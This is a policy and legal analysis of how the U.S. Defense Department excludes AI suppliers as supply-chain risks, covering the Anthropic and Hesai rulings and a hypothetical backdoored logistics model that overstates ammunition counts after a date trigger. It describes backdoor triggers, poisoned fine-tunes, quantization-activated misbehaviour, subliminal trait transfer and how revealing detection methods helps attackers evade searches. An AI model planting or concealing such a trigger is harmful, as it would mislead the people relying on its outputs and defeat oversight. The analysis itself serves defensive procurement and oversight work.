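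Courts often use the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about stopping disability benefits, to decide how much process a person should get. A court weighs the person's interest against the government's, including the cost and delay of extra procedure. It also considers how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help. In the ammunition assistant example, relying on a scan with many false alarms would create a high risk of error, and reviewing the supplier's records could reduce that risk. The government has a strong interest in acting before anyone relies on a false count, but that interest is weaker once the Department has switched the assistant off.

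### The terrorism cases and *Ralls*

In 2001 the D.C. Circuit applied due process to the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations. Two Iranian opposition groups had learned of their listing only after it was final. The court held that the Secretary of State should have told them of her tentative decision, shown them the unclassified material behind it and let them reply, at least in writing. She could keep classified material secret, but she could postpone their chance to reply only by showing a particular need.

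One of the groups later asked the State Department to take it off the list. It could submit evidence, but it could not see the unclassified file that officials were compiling against it. In 2010 the court ruled that this was not enough, because the group had no chance to respond to the file before the decision became final.

The court extended these rules to business in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). President Obama had ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up four wind farm companies near a Navy training site in Oregon. The court held that Ralls should have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

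### *Hesai v. Department of Defense*

Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, applied the same rules to the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies. Hesai makes laser sensors, mostly for self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems. The Department listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued that May. In October the Department withdrew the listing and immediately relisted the company for additional reasons and on new evidence. Hesai saw the file only after the decision was final. A district court upheld the listing, but the D.C. Circuit reversed on August 18, 2026.

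The government argued that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted and could not get. Garcia answered that losing eligibility was itself the injury. The government also cited national security in general terms. Garcia accepted that national security could affect the form of a hearing, for instance to protect classified information, but said it did not by itself justify holding the hearing after the decision.

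More specifically, the government worried that a company with advance warning might spin off assets or conceal its ownership. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument in 1974, when it let officials seize a yacht without notice because someone could have moved, hidden or destroyed it. But the Department had not explained how a warning would lead Hesai, a publicly traded company, to hide anything. Hesai also already knew of the Department's interest, because it had been on the list since January.

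Finally, the government argued that any error was harmless because Hesai had not said what evidence it would have added. Garcia refused to presume that a hearing would have changed nothing, especially since Hesai could not tailor its arguments to a file it had not seen. This part of the ruling would matter a great deal to AI developers, because a developer that has never seen the trigger can hardly explain what it would have said about it.

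Hesai won the right to a hearing, but the court sent the case back without canceling the listing, as it had done in the terrorism cases. By then the Department had listed Hesai again, in June 2026. A supplier that wins only on procedure could therefore remain excluded while the Department holds the hearing it should have held earlier.

The drone maker DJI had lost its due process claim four days earlier, in another opinion by Garcia (2026). Hesai relied on its lost eligibility for contracts, whereas DJI argued only that the label broadly shut it out of its trade, which is a different way to meet the stigma-plus test. *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026) reports that the court rejected three of DJI's four arguments and sent the rest of the case back. DJI stayed on the list.

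### Foreign suppliers

A foreign company with no property or presence in the United States generally has no due process rights under American law. The Iranian groups could bring their claim because the court found they had enough of a presence in the country. Hesai has an American subsidiary. A developer that only publishes weights from abroad would have a much weaker claim, even if thousands of Americans downloaded them. If it had no plans to sell to the government, it might also struggle to show it had lost anything. Garcia left open what would happen to a company whose exclusion was only theoretical.

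Such a developer may still have rights under a statute. Section 4713 requires notice to the source of the product and does not limit this to American sources. A foreign company can also argue that a decision lacks a factual basis. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the Department on August 7 from treating the Chinese pharmaceutical services company WuXi AppTec as a Chinese military company. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the judge found all three of the Department's reasons factually deficient.

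### The hearing Anthropic received

Anthropic is an American company with a large federal business, so its claim to a hearing was stronger than Hesai's. It learned of both designations only after Secretary Hegseth had signed them. The two courts disagreed about whether notice after signing was soon enough.

| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Section 3252 designation; directives by Trump and Hegseth | Section 4713 exclusion |
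| Hearing before the exclusion | Required, because the government had not shown urgency | Not required in these circumstances |
| Chance to respond afterward | Not an adequate substitute | Sufficient, because notice was prompt and the chance fair |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |

Judge Lin found that an earlier hearing could have prevented a basic mistake. Emil Michael assumed in his memo that Anthropic has access to a model after delivery, and Anthropic could readily have explained that it does not. She also saw no emergency, because the remaining danger came from future versions and the Department decides when to put those into use. It therefore had time to ask Anthropic about them first.

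The government argued that Anthropic's growing revenue showed the label had done no real damage. Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she blocked the designation. Before that, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

The D.C. Circuit majority ruled that the Department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it. That opportunity ended on June 3, when the Department reaffirmed the exclusion. Judging by the title of MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process*, Anthropic argued that this later decision could not make up for the lack of a prior hearing.

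The courts split partly because they were applying different statutes. Section 4713 allows a delayed hearing in urgent cases. Section 3252 doesn't provide for a hearing, although the Department's letter under it gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal. Lin was also reviewing Trump's directive and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which offered no agency appeal. But both courts were applying the same Fifth Amendment, and the government can follow a statute and still violate the Constitution, as the Secretary of State did in the 2001 terrorism case.

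The courts also saw different risks. If the danger was remote sabotage, Anthropic could disprove it in a letter. But the majority thought the danger was that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which Anthropic admitted, so on that view a hearing was less likely to change the outcome.

They also disagreed about urgency. The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the Department had needed to act quickly, according to Axios. The majority had some support for this in the recent dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. Anthropic pointed out that the Department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which fits poorly with a claim of urgency. The Department could reasonably answer that it needed time to replace a tool it already relied on but did not want to install it anywhere else. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it called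 the meaning of an urgent national security interest a novel and difficult question.

The majority's ruling is harder to reconcile with *Hesai*, which another panel of the same court decided five weeks earlier. *Hesai* requires a hearing before the decision unless the government shows a particular need to postpone it. The rulings are consistent if the Department's reasons for urgency count as such a showing, but then whether a supplier gets a hearing before the decision depends largely on how closely judges examine those reasons. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic petitioned for rehearing, accusing the panel of departing from circuit precedent and the Secretary of skipping notice that Congress required.

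Until the full court acts, an official can rely on the majority's ruling to exclude first and hear the supplier later. Following *Hesai* would still be wise whenever there is time. If the Department has switched off its own copy of the ammunition assistant but contractors are still running theirs, the official could justify urgency by listing the contractors' systems and explaining what a false count would do in each.

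### Retaliation and pretext

The government can't exclude a company to punish it for its opinions. Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the advocacy had caused the exclusion.

Lin applied the rule that once a company shows its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government must prove it would have acted the same way anyway. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in his post, and Michael cited the company's public statements in his memo as a reason to distrust it. Nothing in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the press. The Department replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. But it had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter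 Claude whatever the contract said, and Lin concluded that accepting the terms would not have protected the company.

The D.C. Circuit majority drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, in a passage reproduced by Reason. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had awarded it a contract anyway. The Department also kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay on AI-powered weapons in January 2026, and acted only after Anthropic refused a contract term that the Department considered essential. The majority thought that even Hegseth's post, despite its insults, was mainly about that refusal. Judge Henderson did not reach the question because she had already concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

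The timing doesn't show whether the Department was reacting to Amodei's refusal of the term or to the publicity, because he refused it in a public statement and the Department acted the next day. Lin had more evidence of punishment because she was also reviewing Trump's directive, which reached agencies with no military role, and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. Those measures went well beyond what was needed to keep a sabotaged model out of military systems.

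The government usually has more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because a customer can end its own contract but can't order other companies to stop dealing with the supplier. She asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and he was reluctant to give a yes or no answer.

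An agency must also give its real reasons, and a court can reject an explanation as pretext if officials invented it to support a decision they had already made. Hegseth signed the formal determination only two business days after he publicly ordered it. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may start with a preferred outcome, but the officials in that case had spent about six weeks reconsidering their decision.

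A dated test report would make both accusations much harder to sustain. If testers recorded the assistant's false count in January and the supplier criticized the Department in February, the report would show a reason for exclusion unrelated to the criticism. If the Department ordered the test after a public quarrel, the result would still be evidence about the model, but the official should be ready to show that competitors' models went through the same test.

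### Which court hears the case

A supplier can challenge a Section 3252 exclusion in federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions. The losing side can appeal to the regional court of appeals. Section 4713 challenges go only to the D.C. Circuit and must be filed within 60 days. Anthropic therefore had two cases at once, and Judge Lin refused in April to pause the district court case, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026).

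The route can greatly affect how quickly a supplier gets a ruling. Lin blocked the Section 3252 designation 17 days after Anthropic sued, while the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide its case even on an expedited schedule.

A delayed hearing can also create a second deadline, because a supplier that challenged only the original exclusion might miss its chance to contest the decision that replaced it. Anthropic challenged the June decision with what *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) calls a protective petition. According to MLex, Anthropic also complained that the government should have told it about the decision sooner.

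Because courts mainly review the administrative record, the supplier needs to get its technical evidence into that record before the Department makes its final decision. Anthropic had no chance to do this before the Section 3252 designation. Lin therefore considered a declaration from Anthropic's head of public sector as background on how Claude works. She also admitted an email from Michael as evidence of pretext. The government objected that Anthropic should have sent the declaration to the Department, but Lin pointed out that the company did not know the basis for the designation until it sued. A supplier that received notice but did not respond could not expect a court to consider evidence from outside the record in the same way.

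### Secret evidence in court

In a Section 4713 case, the government gives the supplier the unclassified part of the record and shows classified material only to the judges, who can uphold an exclusion based on evidence the supplier never sees. This protects intelligence sources, but it means nobody can tell the judges if a test was badly designed.

Section 3252 allows a secretary to limit disclosure, and the government argued that this made its treatment of Anthropic lawful. Lin disagreed, because the power to limit disclosure does not remove the constitutional duty to give notice, and the Department had not shown that any need for secrecy prevented it from doing so.

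The rules also vary by region. In a 2012 case about a charity's frozen assets, the Ninth Circuit allowed the government to use classified evidence but required it to take reasonable steps to reduce the unfairness, and suggested an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance. The D.C. Circuit's decisions in *Ralls*, *Hesai* and the terrorism cases require the government to disclose only the unclassified material. A supplier might therefore learn more about the evidence against it in a California court than in a Section 4713 case.

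### Sharing the trigger and test logs

The supplier needs the testers' saved prompts, outputs and settings to answer a finding about the ammunition assistant. With these, it can repeat the test on the version it released and look for the cause. If the notice states only that the model "contains a backdoor", the supplier can do little except deny it.

But the trigger may be secret. If the Department learned the date from a source inside a foreign intelligence service, revealing it could expose the source. The test logs could also show how the Department searches for backdoors, which would help an attacker avoid the next search. And once notified, a guilty supplier could delete the forged stock reports, or release a new version that no longer reacts to March 2028 but has a different trigger.

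The last danger is like the one the government raised in *Hesai*, and here the government might be able to show a particular need. If the assistant runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier could replace the model within hours of a warning, much as an owner could sail a yacht away. If the Department has its own copy of the weights, the supplier can't change that copy, but the training records would still be at risk.

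| Arrangement | Benefit | Weakness | Status in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the model and records | The supplier cannot erase the behavior from the copy | The supplier may control the only training records | Companies must preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit; neither exclusion statute requires a frozen copy |
| Cleared counsel | A lawyer can challenge secret evidence | The lawyer may need an engineer but be unable to consult one | Used in some bid protests and suggested by the Ninth Circuit; no general right in exclusion cases |
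| Neutral laboratory | Both sides can test the model without handing each other everything | They must agree on a laboratory; its answers may reveal the trigger | Only a possibility; neither statute provides for one |
| Staged disclosure | The Department can secure evidence before revealing the trigger | The supplier has less time to respond | Partly available through Section 4713's limits on notice and its urgent route |

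Keeping a frozen copy of the model is the cheapest of these measures and makes the others more useful. The Department would keep the weights, the surrounding software and its test records. The contract could require the supplier to store training data and saved versions of the model with an outside party. The supplier would benefit too, because the Department could not later change the model or the test to fit its accusation.

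Cleared counsel would work better with help from a cleared engineer. A supplier with a facility clearance, as Anthropic had, may already employ one. But if the Department suspects someone on the supplier's classified team, that engineer may be the wrong person to tell, and an outside expert would be safer.

A neutral laboratory could hold the frozen copy and run tests for both sides. The supplier might ask it to repeat the test with the scheduled deliveries moved to June, and the laboratory could answer without handing over the original prompts. But with enough questions the supplier could work out the trigger, so the laboratory would have to limit or screen the supplier's requests. Commerce did not think independent verification would sufficiently reduce the risk from Kaspersky, and a laboratory is unlikely to satisfy officials whose main worry is the model's next version.

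In a staged disclosure, the Department would first secure its own copy and ask the supplier to preserve its records. It would then describe the symptom, a false stock count, without giving the date. If the supplier independently traced the problem to March 2028, that would support the Department's finding and suggest the supplier was cooperating. Finding nothing would not suggest guilt, because even a developer with full access can miss a well-hidden trigger. The Department would next share the date, prompts and logs, and give the supplier time to test its explanation.

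*Hesai* limits how long an official can wait to disclose evidence. If the trigger is unclassified and the official intends to rely on it, the supplier should normally see it before the final decision. Protecting a detection method might justify withholding the scanner's code, but usually not the prompts that produced the false count.

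## Weighing narrower measures and removing the model

After hearing from the ammunition assistant's supplier, the Department may still believe that the model is dangerous, but that alone does not justify an exclusion. Sections 3252 and 4713 both require a written determination that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" to reduce the risk. The word "reasonably" lets an official count cost and delay against an alternative, rather than having to prove that nothing else could work.

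### Less intrusive measures in the Anthropic cases

Secretary Hegseth made the required statement about Anthropic several times in nearly the same words. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called these statements boilerplate because nothing in the record discussed any particular narrower measure. The notice to Congress is supposed to explain why narrower measures would not be enough, but Hegseth sent six committees identical letters that did not discuss any. Emil Michael later declared that the Department had considered less restrictive means, but he did not name any.

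Judge Lin concluded that Hegseth had probably never made a reasoned determination. The government argued that its procedural errors were harmless, but she answered that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information, and that Congress's silence did not show how it would have responded to a proper briefing.

She also thought the Department could plainly have removed Claude from its national security systems under its ordinary purchasing powers, and Anthropic was willing to help. The government replied in a brief that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Michael had not mentioned that concern in his memo, and Lin pointed to a regulation that generally bars contractors from giving debarred companies subcontracts worth more than $45,000. However, the regulation exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, and a widely sold AI model may well be one. The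 government may therefore have identified a real gap, but only months after the decision.

Anthropic made a similar argument in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said the Department could decline future versions if it did not trust its own tests to find limits hidden in them, according to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach*. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, reports that the judges pressed both sides on whether there were gentler ways to end the relationship.

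The majority accepted the Department's choice. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that Hegseth was "making a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor. The majority also rejected the alternative of declining new versions, because the Department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

The majority's concern about contractors was reasonable, since a use-by-use review of the whole defense industry could take years. But every measure short of exclusion involves some delay, expense and uncertainty. If those drawbacks were always enough to rule out narrower measures, the requirement would never stop an exclusion. An official who suspects a backdoor can ask more specifically whether a given measure would stop the suspected trigger or saboteur. Including a paragraph on each measure in the determination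 would take little effort and make the exclusion easier to defend in either court.

### Which threats each measure meets

Ending the contract stops the Department's own use of the model but not its use inside other companies' products. The supplier may also be able to challenge the termination. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, describes a Court of Federal Claims decision suggesting that judges will look more closely at a termination for convenience if there are signs of pretext, or if several agencies act together for reasons unrelated to the individual contracts. Termination is a good option when the Department dislikes a supplier's terms.

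The Department could also freeze the model by keeping one tested version and refusing all later ones. This protects against a poisoned update but not against a trigger already in the weights. A frozen copy of the ammunition assistant would still start overstating stock on March 1, 2028. Freezing also requires the Department, or a contractor it trusts, to hold the weights, since a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can replace it without telling anyone. Leading developers release new models every few months, so a model frozen for three years would be far behind what an adversary could buy.

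In March 2026, the Department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which roughly amounted to freezing the model at its current version. This made sense if officials feared future versions, but it would have been reckless if they had believed that the current weights held a backdoor.

Retesting every update catches versions that have become worse by accident, as well as crude tampering. It will miss many well-hidden triggers, and a hostile supplier gets another try with each release. Suppose that each new version has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor and that testing catches half of the backdoored ones. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one backdoored version gets through in n releases is:

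P = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)ⁿ

This is 0.5% for one release and about 6% for twelve. Both inputs are invented, but the risk adds up in the same way with other values. The Department can reduce it by updating less often, but it would then be using an older model.

Keeping the model out of certain systems limits the damage but does not make sabotage less likely. Isolating the assistant's network and denying it permission to run commands would not stop an officer from believing a false stock figure, so the Department would also have to keep the assistant away from decisions that nobody checks. Under Section 3252, restricting the model this way comes close to exclusion, because the section covers only national security systems. A narrower version might ban the model from weapons and ammunition planning but allow it to summarize maintenance manuals.

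Cryptographic signatures on the weights protect against someone swapping the model in transit, and training records help investigators trace text poisoned by an outsider or tampering by a rogue employee. Neither helps much against a supplier that planted the backdoor itself, because that supplier would sign the sabotaged weights and could edit the records.

A second supplier is the best protection against refusals and sudden withdrawal. Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Department had many other vendors, which suggests that this protection was already available. A second model can also check the first. If two assistants from unrelated developers read the same stock records and one reports a fifth more shells than the other, someone can count the shells. This check fails if both developers trained on the same poisoned text or built their products on the same open-weight model.

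Monitoring a model in use can shorten the time before anyone notices a false count, but only after the trigger has occurred.

The best combination of measures depends on whom the Department suspects. If a rogue employee tampered with one version, the Department could go back to an earlier version and the supplier could retrain from clean data, so exclusion would be hard to justify. If a hostile government controls the supplier, most of these measures fail because they depend on that supplier for the records, the signatures and the repair. The official can then truthfully write that nothing less than exclusion is reasonably available.

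### Official guidance and contract terms

Several of these measures already appear in government advice. In May 2025 the National Security Agency, two other American agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. It recommends tracking where training data came from, using cryptographic fingerprints to detect changes to it, and signing approved revisions. It also advises organizations that use someone else's model to seek assurances about its training data. Suppliers don't have to follow this advice unless a contract requires it.

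Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense act directs the Department to develop an AI security framework that addresses data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. The framework must build on existing cybersecurity standards, and the Department must put its requirements into acquisition rules. Contract terms based on the framework could make it harder to exclude a supplier that complied with them. If the contract already entitled the Department to training records and signed weights, an official seeking to exclude the supplier would have to explain why using those rights was not a reasonably available measure.

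Current supply chain clauses are much vaguer. Mayer Brown notes that one Department clause requires contractors to "mitigate supply chain risk". A companion notice warns bidders that the government may consider secret intelligence about them and their suppliers. Neither was written for AI or specifies what a contractor should do about a model it downloaded.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs purchasing schedules for the whole government, proposed an AI clause. It would require contractors to disclose the AI systems they use and to use American ones, and it would bar those systems from refusing work because of their suppliers' policies. The disclosure rule would make a suspect model easier to find. The rule on refusals addresses the kind of dispute the Department had with Anthropic, but an assistant that answers a request with a false stock figure would still comply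 with it.

### Removing Claude from the Department and its contractors

In March 2026, the Department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a deadline that fell around the start of September. The order covered all Department systems and networks, and the lists and marketplaces through which the Department buys technology. It also required offices to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defense companies.

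A company can't remove a model until it knows where the model runs. Mayer Brown advised contractors to list every use of Claude in government work, look for substitutes and record what switching would cost. Those records matter because a contractor may be able to claim extra money or time. Contractors can also ask for waivers for individual programs.

The two designations covered different uses. According to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, the government interpreted its Section 3252 designation narrowly in court. The government's lawyer agreed that a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general license to write software for a national security system. The standard clause for Section 4713 exclusions is broader. It bans an excluded source's products "as part of the performance" of a contract, even if the contractor never delivers them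 to the government. A&O Shearman thinks an aggressive reading could cover code written with Claude Code.

The Department can also impose limits separately from an exclusion. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* notes that the Department could tell contractors not to use Claude even as a programming tool, but would need a basis other than the Section 3252 designation to do so.

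The law firm Jones Walker reports that contracting offices sent contractors certification requests that were inconsistent in scope and wording. A company that had used Claude only to draft a few lines of code might truthfully sign one certificate but not another. TechNet (2026) and other trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that the compliance burdens were significant and had no justified connection to the Department's dispute with Anthropic.

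Resellers complicate removal further. The Department used Claude through Anthropic's partner platforms, so canceling its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed every copy. The legal news site Mondaq reported that the General Services Administration put Anthropic's products back on its purchasing schedules on April 3, after Lin blocked the President's directive. A cloud company could therefore offer Claude to civilian agencies but have to keep it out of Department work. Keeping the two separate requires different accounts and controls, and someone has to check that a defense project does not call the model through a general-purpose service.

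Hegseth's original order would have avoided these distinctions by forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026), in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, warned within days that the ban appeared to exceed Section 3252 but that the Department could enforce it informally. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban, then argued that Hegseth could not have meant it literally. Lin struck it down anyway because the Department had never withdrawn it and could have punished companies that ignored it by quietly denying them new contracts.

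A lawful exclusion therefore applies only to work for the Department, so a contractor can keep using the product for other customers. A cloud company can run Claude for banks and still sell storage to the Army. But after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360. Some companies will find that cheaper than making sure the products stay out of their defense work. A lawful exclusion can then have part of the effect of the unlawful ban, which is useful if the model is sabotaged but unfair otherwise.

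### What can remain after removal

Even equipment takes years to remove. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020 to help small telecoms carriers replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, and had to make about $3 billion more available in December 2024. An AI model can be harder to find and remove than a Huawei router, because it has no physical label and anyone with its files can copy them.

Models derived from a banned model are harder to recognize. A scan for the banned file's cryptographic fingerprint would miss any fine-tuned, merged or compressed copy. Comparing weights can often show that one model is a fine-tuned version of another. This comparison doesn't work for a model that only learned from another model's answers, because the two may have no weights in common.

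The family can grow quickly. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published six smaller models, made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's output. A ban on models that DeepSeek developed covers those six fairly clearly. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that an American company trained on R1's answers, or Perplexity's retrained version of R1.

Whether a descendant inherits hidden behavior depends on how someone made it. Fine-tuned copies often do, as the experiments by Zhan and colleagues showed.

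Compression can even trigger behavior that the original model did not show. Companies compress a model by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper computers. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Kazuki Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose weights so that a model behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves, for example by writing insecure code, once a user rounds them. A clean test of the original is therefore weak evidence that a compressed copy on a soldier's laptop is safe.

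Training one model on another's output can also pass on behavior that nobody can see in the text. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, which never mentioned owls. When asked for its favorite animal, the original model chose the owl about 12% of the time, and the newly trained copy more than 60%. Harmful tendencies passed through number lists too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

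The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, so a contractor that used a suspect model's answers to train an unrelated model is less exposed to this kind of inheritance than one that trained a model with the same origin. But reading the answers is not enough to make them safe.

These experiments concerned general tendencies. A trigger is less likely to pass from one model to another through ordinary answers, because the payload appears in the answers only if some of the questions contain the trigger. In 2021 Yunjie Ge and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors in image classifiers tended to disappear when a new model learned from a backdoored one on clean images, but they also designed a backdoor that survived. Image classifiers are much simpler than language models, so this is weak evidence about how often a backdoor would survive in a language model.

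Code that a model wrote remains after the model is removed. If a backdoored programming assistant left a security hole in the Department's inventory software, deleting the assistant would not close it. People can at least read and test that code. The main difficulty is knowing which code to review, since few organizations keep a complete record of which lines a particular model wrote.

### A contractor's tool built on an open-weight model

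Suppose now that a contractor built the ammunition assistant on an open-weight model. An American developer published the original model, and someone using a pseudonym fine-tuned it for logistics work and posted the new version online. The contractor downloaded that version, fine-tuned it again on Army stock forms and sold the assistant to the Department. The contractor also made a compressed copy for laptops and used the assistant's answers to train a small model for its warehouse app. Then the Department's testers find the March 2028 trigger.

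The Department should first switch the assistant off, save a copy and find out where related models are running. Checking them is much easier than the original search because testers now know the trigger and can repeat the paired date test on every version. If they find the false count in the pseudonymous version, the assistant and the compressed copy, but not in the developer's original or the warehouse app, the trigger probably came from the pseudonymous version. Whoever made that version may have planted the trigger or unknowingly used poisoned data.

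Each legal power would cover a different part of this chain:

| Power | What it could reach here | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-work order or termination | The contractor's work on the assistant | The same download in other contractors' tools |
| Section 3252 | The contractor, in purchases for national security systems | An assistant that counts as routine logistics on an unclassified network; the free download |
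| Section 4713 | The contractor, in the Department's technology purchases generally | Other agencies; other contractors that use the same download |
| Council order | The pseudonymous version as a named product, including in systems already running | Renamed copies, unless the order also describes descendants; private use unrelated to government work |
| Debarment | The contractor, if it knew about the trigger and hid it | A contractor that acted in good faith; the download itself |
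| Section 1260H list | Nothing, unless a listed Chinese military company is in the chain | Everyone else |
| Ban by Congress | Any model or company that Congress names | Anything released under another name before Congress acts again |
| Technical rule in contracts, with a network block | The known files on Department networks and in contracts with the rule | Altered files that nobody has identified; contracts without the rule |

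Excluding the contractor would be a poor first choice because a less intrusive measure is available. The contractor can return to the developer's original model and repeat its own fine-tuning on the Army forms, which costs far less than training a new model. It should first check the forms for false stock figures, which could reintroduce the same behavior. The Department would then test the rebuilt assistant for the known trigger and for others, since a clean result on one date does not rule out other problems in the original model.

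The case for exclusion would be stronger if the contractor refused to say where its model came from, or if it had promised a model originally built in America and secretly used the cheaper download. The Department would then have evidence about the contractor's honesty as well as about the model. But debarment might be a better response to the deception than an exclusion for supply chain risk.

A Council order against the pseudonymous version could list the fingerprints of known files and also ban any model fine-tuned, merged or compressed from them. It should exempt the developer's original, so that contractors have a safe model to rebuild on. A ban on models trained only on the banned version's answers would be hard to enforce, because a contractor may not know which model's answers went into a model it bought. It would be more practical to require contractors to disclose such models when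 they know of them and to test them for the trigger.

The order should also set more than one deadline. Six months may be reasonable for replacing software that depends on the assistant, but if a trigger is known, the affected versions should be disconnected at once. The laptops are the easiest to overlook because neither a block nor a remote scan will reach any stored offline in a depot. Someone will have to check those by hand before March 2028.
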